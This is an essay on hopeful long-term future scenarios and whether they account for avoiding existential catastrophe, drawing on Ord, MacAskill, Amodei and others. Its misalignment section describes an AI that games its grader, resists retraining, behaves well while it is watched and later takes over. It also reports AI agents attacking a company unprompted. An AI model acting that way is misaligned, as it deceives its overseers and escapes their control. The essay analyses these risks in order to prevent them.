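# Hopeful scenarios of the long-term future and how they account for avoided catastrophe

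## What is a hopeful scenario, and which dangers must it get past?

A hopeful scenario is a dated, connected story of how the world could go. It ends well, and its author presents it as possible and worth aiming for. Some are written in workshops. In the Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope Special* (2023), a podcast from a Californian technology nonprofit, the presenter reads out six that workshop participants wrote together. Here is a short invented example.

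In one hopeful scenario, set in 2045, energy is so abundant that electricity costs almost nothing in both Lagos and Oslo. Doctors cure most cancers with a course of injections, and dementia has disappeared. No two states have fought a war for fifteen years. AI systems run the laboratories that made most of this possible, and people spend their days on their families and their own projects.

Everything in this story is possible, and none of it is obviously unattractive. But the author skips almost twenty years in which several governments held nuclear weapons and companies built AI systems increasingly more capable than the people supervising them. The author never explains why there was no war or why none of those AI systems escaped human control. Whether that is a fault depends partly on what kind of text the story is.

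### Scenario, forecast, plan and utopia

Take one made-up claim about 2045, that no country has more than a hundred nuclear warheads, and put it in four forms.

- As a forecast: there is a 5% chance that at the end of 2045 no country will have more than a hundred warheads.
- As a plan: the nuclear-armed states should agree by 2032 to cut down to a hundred warheads each by 2045, and should let foreign inspectors watch the dismantling.
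- As a scenario: in 2029 a faulty satellite reading brings two governments within minutes of a launch. The scare gets them into talks, the talks produce inspections in 2033, and after some years in which inspectors find no cheating, the other nuclear states join. In 2045 the last surplus warhead goes to the dismantling hall.
- As a utopia: in the good society nobody threatens anybody with mass death, and the few remaining warheads are museum pieces.

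Forecasts, plans, scenarios and utopias go wrong in different ways. A forecaster who gives many such claims a 5% chance should see about one in twenty come true. A plan fails if its steps would not deliver the cuts, or if their drawbacks would outweigh the benefits. A scenario writer claims only that events could happen this way, so a 2029 without a scare does not refute the scenario. The scenario is weaker if one of its steps is implausible, for instance if two badly frightened governments would more likely build warheads than scrap them. A utopian does not have to explain how to reach the world they describe. Thomas More coined "utopia" in 1516 from the Greek for "not" and "place", as the forum user elteerkers and Skoglund recall in an essay on very positive futures.

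Professional scenario writers strictly separate scenarios from forecasts. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five contrasting stories and no estimate of their likelihood. For the original 2023 set, the office picked five uncertainties, such as how capable AI becomes, and gave each two extreme outcomes, which makes 32 combinations. It discarded the incoherent ones, which left 13, and asked experts to vote for the five most informative. The office also deliberately leaves out anything the UK government might do, so that officials can test their policies against the stories. A hopeful scenario usually has to include the policy, because the policy is what makes the ending good.

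The AI Futures Project calls *AI 2040*, its long year-by-year story published in July 2026, "a recommendation, not a prediction", but also thinks it "plausible enough to aim for". The story is therefore both a scenario and a plan, and readers can fairly judge it by the standards of each. The nonprofit's earlier *AI 2027* was an attempt at forecasting. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarizes its outcome as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

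### Existential catastrophe and existential security

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the earth and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and the last people die. Most of the loss happened long before the extinction, when the regime made escape impossible. Someone writing a hopeful scenario can include such a regime by accident, because a world with cheap energy and cured cancers could still have a government that nobody can ever remove.

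The word "permanently" also causes a problem. Suppose the regime leaves a slight chance of escape. If people do escape, their potential was never permanently destroyed, yet the takeover was surely the kind of event that "existential catastrophe" is meant to describe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore proposed defining an existential catastrophe as the loss of a large fraction of expected value, meaning the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. If the takeover cuts the chance of a flourishing future from 80% to 4%, and other futures are worth roughly nothing, expected value falls by 95%. The takeover is then an existential catastrophe even if people later escape. Ord seems to have returned to the definition by lost potential in his book *The Precipice* (2020), though the two definitions classify most events the same way.

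Getting through the next decades without such a catastrophe would not make humanity safe, since fifteen years of peace by 2045 might be only luck. Ord calls safety existential security, a condition in which existential risk "is low and stays low". The passages collected in *What is existential security?* divide the work into preserving humanity's potential by getting clear of the immediate dangers, and protecting it by building safeguards that also deal with dangers nobody has met yet. The risk need not reach zero, but even a small risk adds up over time if it never shrinks.

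### How a capable system could end the story

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually every intellectual task. Misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. In the fastest of the Government Office for Science's trajectories, AI outperforms human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2030. In the accompanying scenario, misaligned systems pose severe risks while competing developers neglect safety.

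Misalignment requires no malice, and no consciousness either. The usual argument that it could be catastrophic goes in steps.

1. Developers do not write a modern AI system's goals into it line by line. They train it, strengthening whatever internal processes produce outputs that score well. Suppose a company trains a research system on problems that an automatic grader marks. The system might end up aiming at solved problems, or it might end up aiming at high marks. In training both aims lead to the same behaviour, so the company cannot tell from behaviour alone which one it has.
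2. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more computing power, more money and less interference. A system that aims at high marks has a reason to take control of the grader, and a reason to stop anyone from retraining it.
3. A system able to work this out can also work out that early misbehaviour leads to correction. It may therefore behave well for as long as people could catch it and switch it off.
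4. If the system is far better than people at hacking, persuasion and planning, and if companies and armies have already handed it much of their work, its eventual attempt could succeed. People would then have no way to take control back, and most of what humanity might have done would be lost, even if some people lived on.

None of these steps is certain. The first shows only that a wrong goal is possible, not that it is likely, and training may well produce goals that are close enough. The middle two assume a system that makes long-term plans to bring about some state of the world. A system that only answers the question it is given is less worrying. The last depends heavily on how fast capabilities improve. If they improve slowly, weaker systems will probably make clumsy attempts first, and developers can learn from them. In an intelligence explosion, where AI systems do the AI research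 and progress becomes very rapid, developers may have no time to learn. In a hopeful scenario, at least one of these steps must fail.

### Why nuclear war is a different problem

The arsenals for a nuclear war already exist, and the danger is that people might use them in a crisis. In a Future of Life Institute podcast interview about his book *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord says nuclear weapons first gave humanity the power to threaten its own survival. He puts the natural risks, such as asteroids, below about 1 in 1,000 per century, because humanity has already lasted some 2,000 centuries. Small circumstances can decide whether nuclear weapons are used. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, a Soviet submarine captain ordered the firing of a nuclear torpedo, and the flotilla commander, who happened to be aboard, talked him out of it.

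The danger of nuclear war recurs every year that the weapons stand ready. In a hopeful scenario that runs to 2045, the world must avoid such a war every year or reduce the arsenals along the way. The danger from AI changes as systems become more capable. The Government Office for Science cites measurements by the research group METR in which the software tasks that leading systems complete on their own about half the time grew from roughly 4 minutes of work in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. The office warns that this does not carry over to work in general. Safeguards that work on this year's systems may fail on next year's. But a good enough solution to alignment might make the danger fall and keep falling, whereas a year of peace between nuclear powers does not lower the risk in later years.

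Nuclear war and AI takeover also differ in how likely they are to be final. Ord guesses that humanity would survive a full-scale nuclear war, though he stresses that nobody knows. In *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) likewise think extinction would be hard to reach without one decisive blow, since some survivors could live on stored food or by hunting and gathering. They are much less confident about what follows. If survivors returned to farming but lost industry, they tentatively rate the chances that industry would come back and that it never would as comparable. The industrial revolution in Britain may have been a fluke, and the mild climate that farming seems to need may not last long enough for another. Nuclear war could thus become an existential catastrophe slowly, if humanity never recovered. Survivors of an AI takeover would be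 worse placed in one respect, because the AI could go on planning against them.

Nuclear weapons and AI also differ in their benefits. The 2045 story would lose nothing good without the warheads, but it might lose the cures without AI, since AI systems ran the laboratories. As elteerkers and Skoglund point out, safe AI has more potential to bring about very good things than nuclear technology does. An author who wants those things usually cannot get past the AI danger by supposing that nobody built the technology.

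### Existential hope

Cotton-Barratt and Ord's paper also introduced the terms "existential eucatastrophe", for an event after which there is much more expected value than before, and "existential hope", for the chance of such an event. They borrowed "eucatastrophe" from J. R. R. Tolkien, who coined it for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. Their examples of existential eucatastrophes are the origin of life, escape from a worldwide tyranny, and the passing of a "great filter", the economist Robin Hanson's term for a step that life is very unlikely to get past on its way to a lasting civilisation. Getting past such a step greatly raises expected value because success was so improbable beforehand.

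By this definition, the eucatastrophe in the 2045 story, if there was one, was whatever turned survival from doubtful to likely in the years the story skips. The energy and the cancer cures probably don't count.

The Foresight Institute, which has done the most to spread both terms, uses them more loosely. Elteerkers, who runs its existential hope programme, and Skoglund report that the institute's website lists safe fusion energy and cryopreservation (the storage of bodies or tissue at very low temperatures) among possible eucatastrophes. But Cotton-Barratt has said that even automating all the labour needed for everyone to live comfortably would not obviously qualify, because its effect on the long-run future is unclear. In *Re-launching Existentialhope.com*, the institute offered 0.15 ether, a cryptocurrency, for a word to replace "eucatastrophe" that would make people think of a big positive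 surprise. Its Existential Hope newsletter, in *What if the future could actually be good?*, now defines existential hope as the belief that people can build a future in which humanity flourishes as well as survives.

Someone can believe in a good future for years without any view on how the danger passes. Anyone who states a chance of one can reasonably be asked how they know, and should lower it when the news is bad. There is still a decent case for using "hopeful" in the looser sense of belief. Allison Duettmann, Foresight's chief executive, argues that many projects already identify threats while very few offer guidance on what to aim for, though she also speaks of mapping peril along with promise. Her argument is a reason to write hopeful scenarios, but it doesn't help readers judge whether one of them could happen.

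### How long is the long term?

Baum and colleagues define the long term as the entire period in which human civilisation could continue to exist. They count as human any civilisation that traces back to the people alive now, including one led by a descendant species or by machines that people built. Earth itself should become uninhabitable between a few hundred million and a few billion years from now, as the Sun grows hotter. On that scale 2045 is very soon, and a pleasant 2045 matters to the long term mainly through its lasting effects.

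"Long-term trajectories of human civilization" sorts civilisation's possible paths into four classes. On a status quo trajectory, civilisation stays broadly as it is. On a catastrophe trajectory, one or more events greatly harm it, whether or not it recovers. On a technological transformation trajectory, a radical breakthrough, in AI for example, puts it on a fundamentally different course, for better or worse. On an astronomical trajectory, it expands beyond Earth. The classes overlap, since a breakthrough can lead to a catastrophe or to expansion beyond Earth.

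Baum and colleagues doubt that the status quo can last. Farming and industry each transformed how people lived, technology is changing fast now, and the record of mass extinctions gives little reason to expect another billion years of the same. They acknowledge that they may be underestimating how resilient present civilisation is. If they are right, an author cannot secure a very long future by assuming that the world stops changing at some comfortable date. Surviving that long may require transformative technology or settlement in space, but the technologies they discuss, including AI, could also cause catastrophe.

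A reader can therefore ask three questions of any hopeful scenario, close to the ones the sociologist Erik Olin Wright asked of proposals for social reform. The first is whether the outcome is good. People disagree about this more than authors tend to expect. Baum and colleagues cite an estimate that 68 billion animals were slaughtered for food in 2012, and a reader who gives those lives much weight might think a 2045 with free electricity and the same farms is bad. The second is whether the outcome could last. An author can answer this without describing a finished society. It is enough to describe what the philosopher William MacAskill calls viatopia, an intermediate state on track for a near-best future, but something must keep the risks down after the story ends. The third is whether we could get there from the present, starting with the arsenals and AI companies of 2026. The invented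 story has an attractive outcome for people, but it doesn't explain what keeps the peace for fifteen years or describe any event that leads to it from the present.

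## Must a hopeful vision explain how the danger passed?

Most utopias, like the invented story about 2045, begin after the difficult part is over. A traveller reaches the good society, admires it and asks how it works. In a few, the traveller also asks how it came about, and the answers are still useful examples of what such an explanation can do.

### Older utopias

In Edward Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward* (1888), a man falls asleep in Boston in 1887 and wakes in 2000 to find that the whole United States works as one cooperative enterprise. His host explains that companies merged into larger and larger trusts until the nation took over the last of them, without any fighting. William Morris, the English designer and socialist, disliked the book and wrote *News from Nowhere* (1890) partly in reply. His narrator also wakes in a better century, in an England without money, prisons or a government,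 but Morris devotes a long chapter, "How the Change Came", to the transition. An old man called Hammond tells the narrator that it was "war from beginning to end", and describes concessions that satisfied nobody, soldiers firing on a crowd in Trafalgar Square, a general strike and a civil war.

The chapter makes Morris's utopia easier to criticise. A reader can ask why the winners of a civil war would let the state dissolve when winners usually prefer to run it. Bellamy's reader can ask why the owners of the last great trusts gave them up so meekly. Both are good objections that readers could not have raised if Morris and Bellamy had described only the finished society.

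H. G. Wells wrote *The World Set Free* (1914) before anyone knew how to release atomic energy on a large scale. In the novel, pilots drop atomic bombs that go on exploding for years, and most of the world's capitals burn. The surviving rulers then meet at Brissago, give up their separate powers and found a world government. One king hides some bombs and tries to destroy the assembly, and the others stop him. The turning point in this story is the disaster itself, which nobody prevents.

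This route works only if the war stops while the survivors can still rebuild, and if they then draw the right lesson from it. Both are doubtful. Governments that knew what had happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki still built tens of thousands of warheads, so the survivors may not draw that lesson. This plot would work even less well for misaligned AI, because after a successful takeover no human rulers would have the power to meet and make reforms.

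Friedrich Engels had already criticized utopias that lacked a believable route to them in *Socialism: Utopian and Scientific* (1880). His targets were Henri de Saint-Simon, Charles Fourier and Robert Owen, who designed better societies in their heads and hoped to spread them through propaganda and model communities. Engels admired some of their ideas. But he argued that if a good society needs only a clever person to think of it, its arrival is a lucky accident, and the same person might as well have been born five hundred years earlier and spared everyone the suffering in between. He wanted to know which forces already at work in society would bring the change about.

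His own answer was that capitalism would produce both its crises and the class that would end it. That forecast has held up poorly. Engels and Marx also left the opposite gap in their work. They described how a new society would come about but said little about what it would be like, since Marx mocked the idea of writing recipes for the kitchens of the future. Revolutionaries who later took power in their names found little in either man's work about how to limit that power.

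In *Envisioning Real Utopias* (2010), Erik Olin Wright asked whether a proposed society is desirable, viable (able to last) and achievable. Many desirable societies are not viable, and many viable ones are not achievable. He described possible routes, including revolutionary breaks, alternatives that people build in the gaps of the existing economy, and compromises that work through the state. But he thought nobody could say much about what will be achievable decades from now, because that depends on unforeseeable circumstances. It also depends partly on belief, since people rarely attempt something they think could never work. That is a reason to study viability first, even when no route is known.

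Wright's advice to postpone the question of how to reach a better future suits cooperatives and basic incomes better than it suits superintelligence. If a cooperative fails, its members can try again with better rules, but an existential catastrophe would leave either no survivors or survivors with no power to try again. Postponing the question may therefore make the better future impossible to reach.

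### What recent visions say about the danger

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom deliberately doesn't explain how humanity avoided catastrophe. He supposes that it has built superintelligence safely and governs itself reasonably well, and he asks what people would then do with their lives. The problem goes beyond jobs. If a drug keeps people fit, they have less reason to go running, and if a robot looks after children better than their parents can, even parenting starts to look optional. Bostrom had already written at length in *Superintelligence* (2014) about how the development of such systems could go wrong. Because *Deep Utopia* asks what would follow if it went right, an AI takeover in 2035 wouldn't make his answer wrong.

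In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, proposes a two-step route past the danger. Developers should first solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems robustly learn and act on what people collectively want over the long term. They should then make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated with any person, company or country. Altman spends much more of the essay on the wonders he expects. He also writes that the least likely part of the work is already behind us, and ends by wishing that humanity may pass "uneventfully through superintelligence".

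In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answers that the wonders are "not the hard part". Telling developers to solve alignment identifies the problem but not a way to solve it. Solving alignment may also conflict with giving everybody a superintelligence and wide freedom to use it, because it is unclear what would make all of those systems act on what people collectively want. Altman expects people to adapt to almost anything, but Mowshowitz points out that there are things people can't adapt to, such as decapitation.

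Mowshowitz allows Altman one excuse for being vague. An executive who proposed a new social contract today would draw attacks over painful trade-offs that nobody has to make yet, and a much richer humanity that was still alive and in control could settle them later. This is a decent reason to be vague about how to share the wealth, but not about alignment, because people may get no chance to repair a failure there.

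Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, another AI company, treats different dangers very differently in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He describes the five to ten years after AI begins to outperform Nobel Prize winners in most fields, "if everything goes right". He thinks such systems could speed up the major discoveries in biology tenfold or more, because they would design and run experiments as well as analyse the data. He addresses misaligned AI in a parenthesis in his account of what limits progress, where he says that an aligned system would not want to break laws or harm people, and that an unaligned one would bring the discussion back to risks. He says he doesn't know whether the world he describes is realistic.

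For war and dictatorship, though, Amodei proposes what he calls an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, scale AI up quickly and delay its rivals' access to the same hardware. It would then use its military superiority as a threat and offer a share in AI's benefits to bring in more countries, until its adversaries would do better to join than to compete. Because Amodei spells out these steps, readers can see where they might fail. A nuclear-armed adversary that expects to fall behind for good may act before that happens. A coalition that scales up quickly also has less time to find out whether its systems are aligned, so the strategy could lower the risk of war or dictatorship while raising the risk from misaligned AI.

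*The Adolescence of Technology*, which Amodei published in 2026, addresses the dangers his earlier essay left out. He writes that the earlier essay described a civilisation that had already "made it through to adulthood". The new one opens with a scene from the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer says she would ask an alien civilisation how it survived its technological adolescence without destroying itself. Amodei sorts the dangers into five groups: AI systems with harmful goals of their own, destructive misuse, seizures of power, economic disruption, and the indirect effects of very rapid change. On misalignment, he rejects the argument that training inevitably produces systems that seek power, and says that people who don't build AI are often too confident in neat theories about it. But training produces many strange behaviours, and he thinks some of them could turn out to be persistent,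 coherent and destructive. He thinks the odds are good if people act decisively and carefully.

By September, Amodei wanted the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gives two reasons. AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though no one had asked them to. He suggests three steps.

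1. Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

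He wants the delay to give researchers time to study alignment. He argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because studying alignment in that year's weak systems was like studying human psychology in bacteria. Today's systems misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, and he believes that another year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

This plan does explain how the danger might be passed, and it drew substantive objections within days. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed the plan, while President Trump rejected a slowdown and Beijing spoke of a "Cold War playbook". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should police itself at all, and noted that Amodei's own company was leading the race and preparing to sell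 shares to the public. The governments' reactions threaten the steps that need states to cooperate, and Karpf's question bears on whether voluntary evaluation is enough. The 2024 essay's treatment of misalignment could not have drawn such specific objections, because it contained no steps.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reports that outside evaluators have begun work at Anthropic and welcomes a hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents. He asks for laws that would require risk assessments and audits and would limit how far AI systems may improve themselves unchecked. He still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable. He also denies that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because he thinks people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*,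 Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. The risk surely depends on choices, but it doesn't follow that the available choices can make it very small. Only a fuller account of what researchers would do with the time gained by pacing could show that.

### Survival, and the value of what follows

William MacAskill gives the best-known argument for thinking about destinations even while the danger lasts. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, splits the value of the future into two factors:

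expected value = chance of surviving × value of the future if we survive

Surviving here means avoiding near-term catastrophes such as extinction or permanent disempowerment. MacAskill counts any future after such a catastrophe as worth roughly nothing. The other factor runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best future humanity could feasibly reach.

Suppose we have an 80% chance of surviving, and the future, if we survive, will be 10% as good as it could be. The expected value of the future is then 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise it to 1 × 0.1 = 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Leaving the risk alone and making the surviving futures as good as possible would raise it to 0.8 × 1 = 0.80, a gain of 0.72, or 36 times as much. Even improving the surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% would add as much value as removing the risk.

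MacAskill says these numbers are close to his own views. The result depends mostly on the 10% figure, which many people would find strangely low for a world without disease or war. He sets it that low because a society like ours without its obvious flaws might still be far worse than the best that could exist. Someone who thinks such a society already achieves most of what matters might say 70%, and then the perfect future would offer a gain of only 0.24, compared with 0.14 for abolishing the risk. The comparison also leaves out how hard each task is. MacAskill accepts that improving the long-run future may be much less tractable than preventing catastrophes, so he claims only that the two deserve similar priority.

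The formula's two factors, the chance of survival and the value of the future if we survive, affect each other, so it gives less support than it seems to for describing a good future without explaining how the danger passed. MacAskill notes that a world that only just escapes extinction is more likely than most to be badly coordinated or vulnerable later. The means of escape can also make the future worse. If a permanent worldwide surveillance state raised the chance of survival from 80% to 95% but halved the value of what followed from 0.1 to 0.05, expected value would fall from 0.08 to 0.0475. An author who describes only the good future hasn't yet shown that there is a safe way to reach it that doesn't also make it worse.

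In *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill argues against trying to design the best future now. Utopians work out an ideal society and aim for it, and he thinks their record is bad because later generations find most of those societies repellent. Protopians, a term he takes from the futurist Kevin Kelly, solve the most urgent problems one at a time, an approach Karl Popper had earlier called piecemeal engineering. MacAskill sees much to like in this but doubts that it can cope with superintelligence, when many huge problems will arrive together. For example, someone must decide whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security, and a list of urgent problems doesn't settle which matters more.

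His alternative is to aim for viatopia, an intermediate state. People lost in the wilderness may not know where they should end up, but they know that higher ground would help them look around. Similarly, he argues, societies with very different aims would all benefit from material abundance, scientific knowledge and the ability to avoid war, and would want to keep a wide range of futures open.

A Popperian could reply that small reforms have a great advantage, because their mistakes show up while still small. This is a serious objection to any grand plan, but it is weaker where the first big mistake could leave no chance to correct it.

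MacAskill's list also includes very low catastrophic risk. So viatopia, like the utopias it replaces, is a state in which the danger has already passed, and someone still has to explain how the world got there. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that reducing the risk that far probably requires large and irreversible decisions about global governance and the use of AI. Those are among the decisions MacAskill wants to postpone until people are wiser.

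Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) offers a partial answer, recommending arrangements that expire unless governments renew them. Its example is Intelsat, the multinational project that built the first global communications satellite network. Intelsat began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent ones started after five years, and those agreements took effect four years later. The temporary terms helped bring in other countries alongside the United States. A temporary treaty on AI might likewise get the world through some dangerous years without permanently settling how it is governed. However, nobody could have used satellites to seize control of everything before the renewal date, so the precedent shows that temporary terms can attract members, but not that they would hold if someone had that chance.

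### Why the omission matters

The strongest complaint in *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* is that most visions "lack a theory of transition". They describe a stable, pleasant arrangement but skip the years when AI is advancing fast, the institutions for managing it are unfinished and nobody has settled who will hold power. Most of the bad outcomes begin in those years, and most of the decisions that people alive now can influence are made then too.

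One hope is that abundance will end conflict. If AI makes the world enormously richer, a country would gain little by fighting for a larger share, since even a modest share would satisfy nearly everything it wants. AI negotiators could make bargains easier to reach, and good defences could make attacks futile. All this might be true once abundance arrives, but until then each power has a reason to grab the best position while it can. The survey warns of such a "last scramble". The prospect of a huge prize could even make the scramble worse. A vision could therefore be right about every feature of the peaceful world even if competition for its riches would keep people from reaching it.

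How the danger passed may also determine who holds power afterward. MacAskill argues in *How to Make the Future Better* that if AI progress becomes very rapid, the company, country or group of countries that controls superintelligence might become something close to a world government. It would have to choose whose instructions the system follows, and the system might soon do nearly all of the world's work. A promise that thousands of independent communities will flourish after that depends on the controller having been willing to give power away, which is part of how the danger passed.

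Omission can also mislead in a simpler way, by making the transition to advanced AI look easy. An author who covers cancer, energy and work in detail but gives alignment a single clause may leave that impression, whatever they believe privately. This worry is strongest when the author runs an AI company, because a public that thinks the transition is easy will ask less of the people managing it. Amodei raises a related concern in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He writes that companies that talk constantly about AI's benefits can look like propagandists, or as if they are trying to distract people from the downsides, and gives this as one of his reasons for usually talking about risks.

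### Why an author may leave it out

A description of a future can still be useful without an explanation of how people reached it. People can judge whether they would want to live in Bostrom's solved world without knowing how anyone solved it. That judgement matters because people could put a lot of effort into creating a bad future. Bostrom's questions about purpose apply whether the machines came from one careful laboratory or from an international project.

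A goal also helps people reason backwards. Suppose we want communities with very different values to live side by side, and we want everyone to be free to leave any of them. Somebody must then protect the right to leave, even against AI systems much more capable than any court. But whoever can overrule those systems will hold power that nobody can escape. The forum survey arrives at this problem by starting from a picture of the good society, and lawyers and engineers could begin work on it today. The survey also finds that better tools for forecasting, negotiating and coordinating would help in nearly every vision it covers, a practical conclusion that doesn't depend on knowing how we would get there.

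Also, nobody knows the route. Wells correctly predicted that states would build atomic bombs, but he was wrong about almost everything he had politicians do next. Adding detail makes a scenario less likely to be right. If it has five steps and each has an 80% chance given the ones before, the whole sequence has about a 33% chance. Real scenarios contain far more than five steps. An author who insists on a particular story can end up defending it long after events have diverged from it.

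This is a good objection to demanding a forecast, but a much weaker one to demanding an example. One connected story in which the danger passes shows that the author has found at least one way through and has exposed it to criticism. The other two arguments also have limits. People can judge Lisbon separately from the flight because the flight doesn't change Lisbon, but the road to a post-AI society may well change that society. And reasoning backwards only helps if somebody eventually carries it back to the present, because stopping at the institutions of the good society leaves the dangerous years unexplained.

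### Which claims need an explanation?

The dispute is easier to settle once it is clear what the author is claiming. Someone who says only that a certain future would be good doesn't need to explain how the danger passed, but they should say in a sentence that they have assumed it did. This removes most of the risk that readers will take silence for reassurance.

Anyone who claims that the good future would last must also describe the safeguards that would keep the risks down after the story ends, but doesn't have to explain how the world first built them. MacAskill can therefore describe viatopia without explaining how it was built, as long as he includes the safeguards.

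Anyone who presents a hopeful scenario is claiming that a good future could really happen, starting from today, and so must describe at least one believable route past each danger that might otherwise prevent it. Solving AI alignment, for example, would not remove the threat of nuclear missiles. The route can be rough, and the writer can admit that others may be more likely, but it has to specify who does what so that critics can question whether it is believable.

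Claims about the odds of avoiding catastrophe need the most support. Altman writes that most of the path ahead "is now lit", and Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Describing one possible way past the danger is not enough to support such claims, because even a very unlikely event could happen in some way. The author has to give reasons to think that catastrophe is more likely to be avoided than to happen.

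An author who recommends that governments scale AI up quickly, or slow it down, also has to show that doing so would make one danger less likely without making another worse by a similar amount. Supporters of the entente strategy therefore have to address the risk of misalignment, and supporters of pacing have to address the risk that a rival might not slow down.

If the 2045 story is meant to find out whether readers would enjoy free electricity and long lives, it needs only one more sentence, stating the assumption that the danger passed. To convince readers that the world could get there, it would have to describe what happened in the almost twenty years before 2045.

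## How low must the risk fall for a long future to be likely?

Even if the 2045 story convincingly explained how humanity got through the missing years, every later year would still carry some chance of disaster, and those chances would add up over time.

### The survival formula

To last ten centuries, humanity has to get through each of them in turn. Write r₁ for the chance of an existential catastrophe in the first century, r₂ for the chance in the second century if the first passed without one, and so on. The chance of lasting T centuries is then

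(1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − r_T)

When a risk r is small, 1 − r almost equals e^(−r), where e is about 2.718. Multiplying powers of e adds up their exponents, so the product is roughly

e^(−(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T))

Survival therefore depends on the sum of all the risks. The periods can be years or months. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives the example of a 1% monthly risk, which adds up to 0.12 over a year and means an 11% chance of catastrophe.

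| Risk of catastrophe | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 1,000,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 every century | 16% | about 1 in 80 million | practically none |
| 0.1% every year | 37% | about 1 in 22,000 | practically none |
| 1 in 6, then 1 in 12, 1 in 18, 1 in 24 and so on, by century | 60% | 41% | 19% |
| 1 in 6, halving every century | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Any constant risk eventually makes catastrophe almost certain. A yearly risk of 0.1% gives humanity a less than even chance of surviving 1,000 years. Even a risk that keeps falling may not fall fast enough. If it is 1 in 6 in the first century, 1 in 12 in the second, 1 in 18 in the third and so on, the risks still add up without limit, and the chance of survival slowly drops towards zero. If the risk starts at 1 in 6 and halves every century, the risks never add up to more than one third, and the chance of survival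 never drops below about 70%.

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) state that humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the sum of the risks it faces over time is finite. A finite sum makes a long future possible, but not necessarily likely. For at least an even chance of survival, the sum can be no more than about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. Spread evenly over a million years, that allows a yearly risk of about 1 in 1.4 million. For comparison, Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the yearly risk of extinction from natural disasters is below 1 in 870,000. So for a million-year future to be likely, the risk from our own weapons and machines would have to fall to roughly the same level as the risk from asteroids and volcanoes.

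The budget can also run out quickly. The AI Futures Project gives the example of limiting the existential risk from each leading AI company to 1% a month. One company that stayed exactly at this limit for thirty months would use 0.30 of the budget, equivalent to a 26% chance of catastrophe.

### Estimates of the current risk

In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 6. He gives unaligned AI about 1 in 10, engineered pandemics 1 in 30, and nuclear war and climate change about 1 in 1,000 each. He calls these rough personal judgements. He also guesses that humanity has about an even chance of avoiding every existential catastrophe and fulfilling its potential. This century would use 0.18 of the budget of 0.69, leaving 0.51 for all later centuries together. If the risk stayed at 1 in 6, humanity would use up the rest in less than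 three more centuries.

The most careful attempt to get beyond one person's judgement is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the participants as experts on the various dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The median expert gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3% and about 0.4%.

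The organisers hoped the two groups would persuade each other. *The Extinction Tournament* describes the teams and the cash prizes for accuracy, and reports that in most categories of risk the groups did not converge. In *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a forum writer whose estimate for AI is much higher than 3% admits that reading the results didn't change it.

It is hard to know whether to trust the superforecasters or the experts. Superforecasters earned their reputations on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and no one could be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction. The experts know more about the dangers, but many of them presumably chose their fields because they already thought the dangers were serious.

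Other estimates are much higher. Participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave extinction by 2100 a median chance of 19%. In the AI Futures Project's worked example, as Gan reports it, a full-speed transition to AI that dominates top human experts brings a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control. That alone would use up the 0.69 twice over. The estimates differ partly because they answer different questions, since Ord's figure includes permanent tyrannies and the AI Futures Project's assumes that nobody slows down. But the experts and superforecasters in the tournament answered the same question and still disagreed.

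The disagreement between superforecasters and experts matters a lot for how urgent the danger is, but less for whether risk must fall. If risk stayed at the superforecasters' 1%, humanity would have only a 28% chance of lasting 10,000 years. If it stayed at the experts' 6%, humanity would have a 45% chance of lasting even 1,000 years. People who are optimistic about this century therefore still need a reason to expect later centuries to be safer.

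### The time of perils

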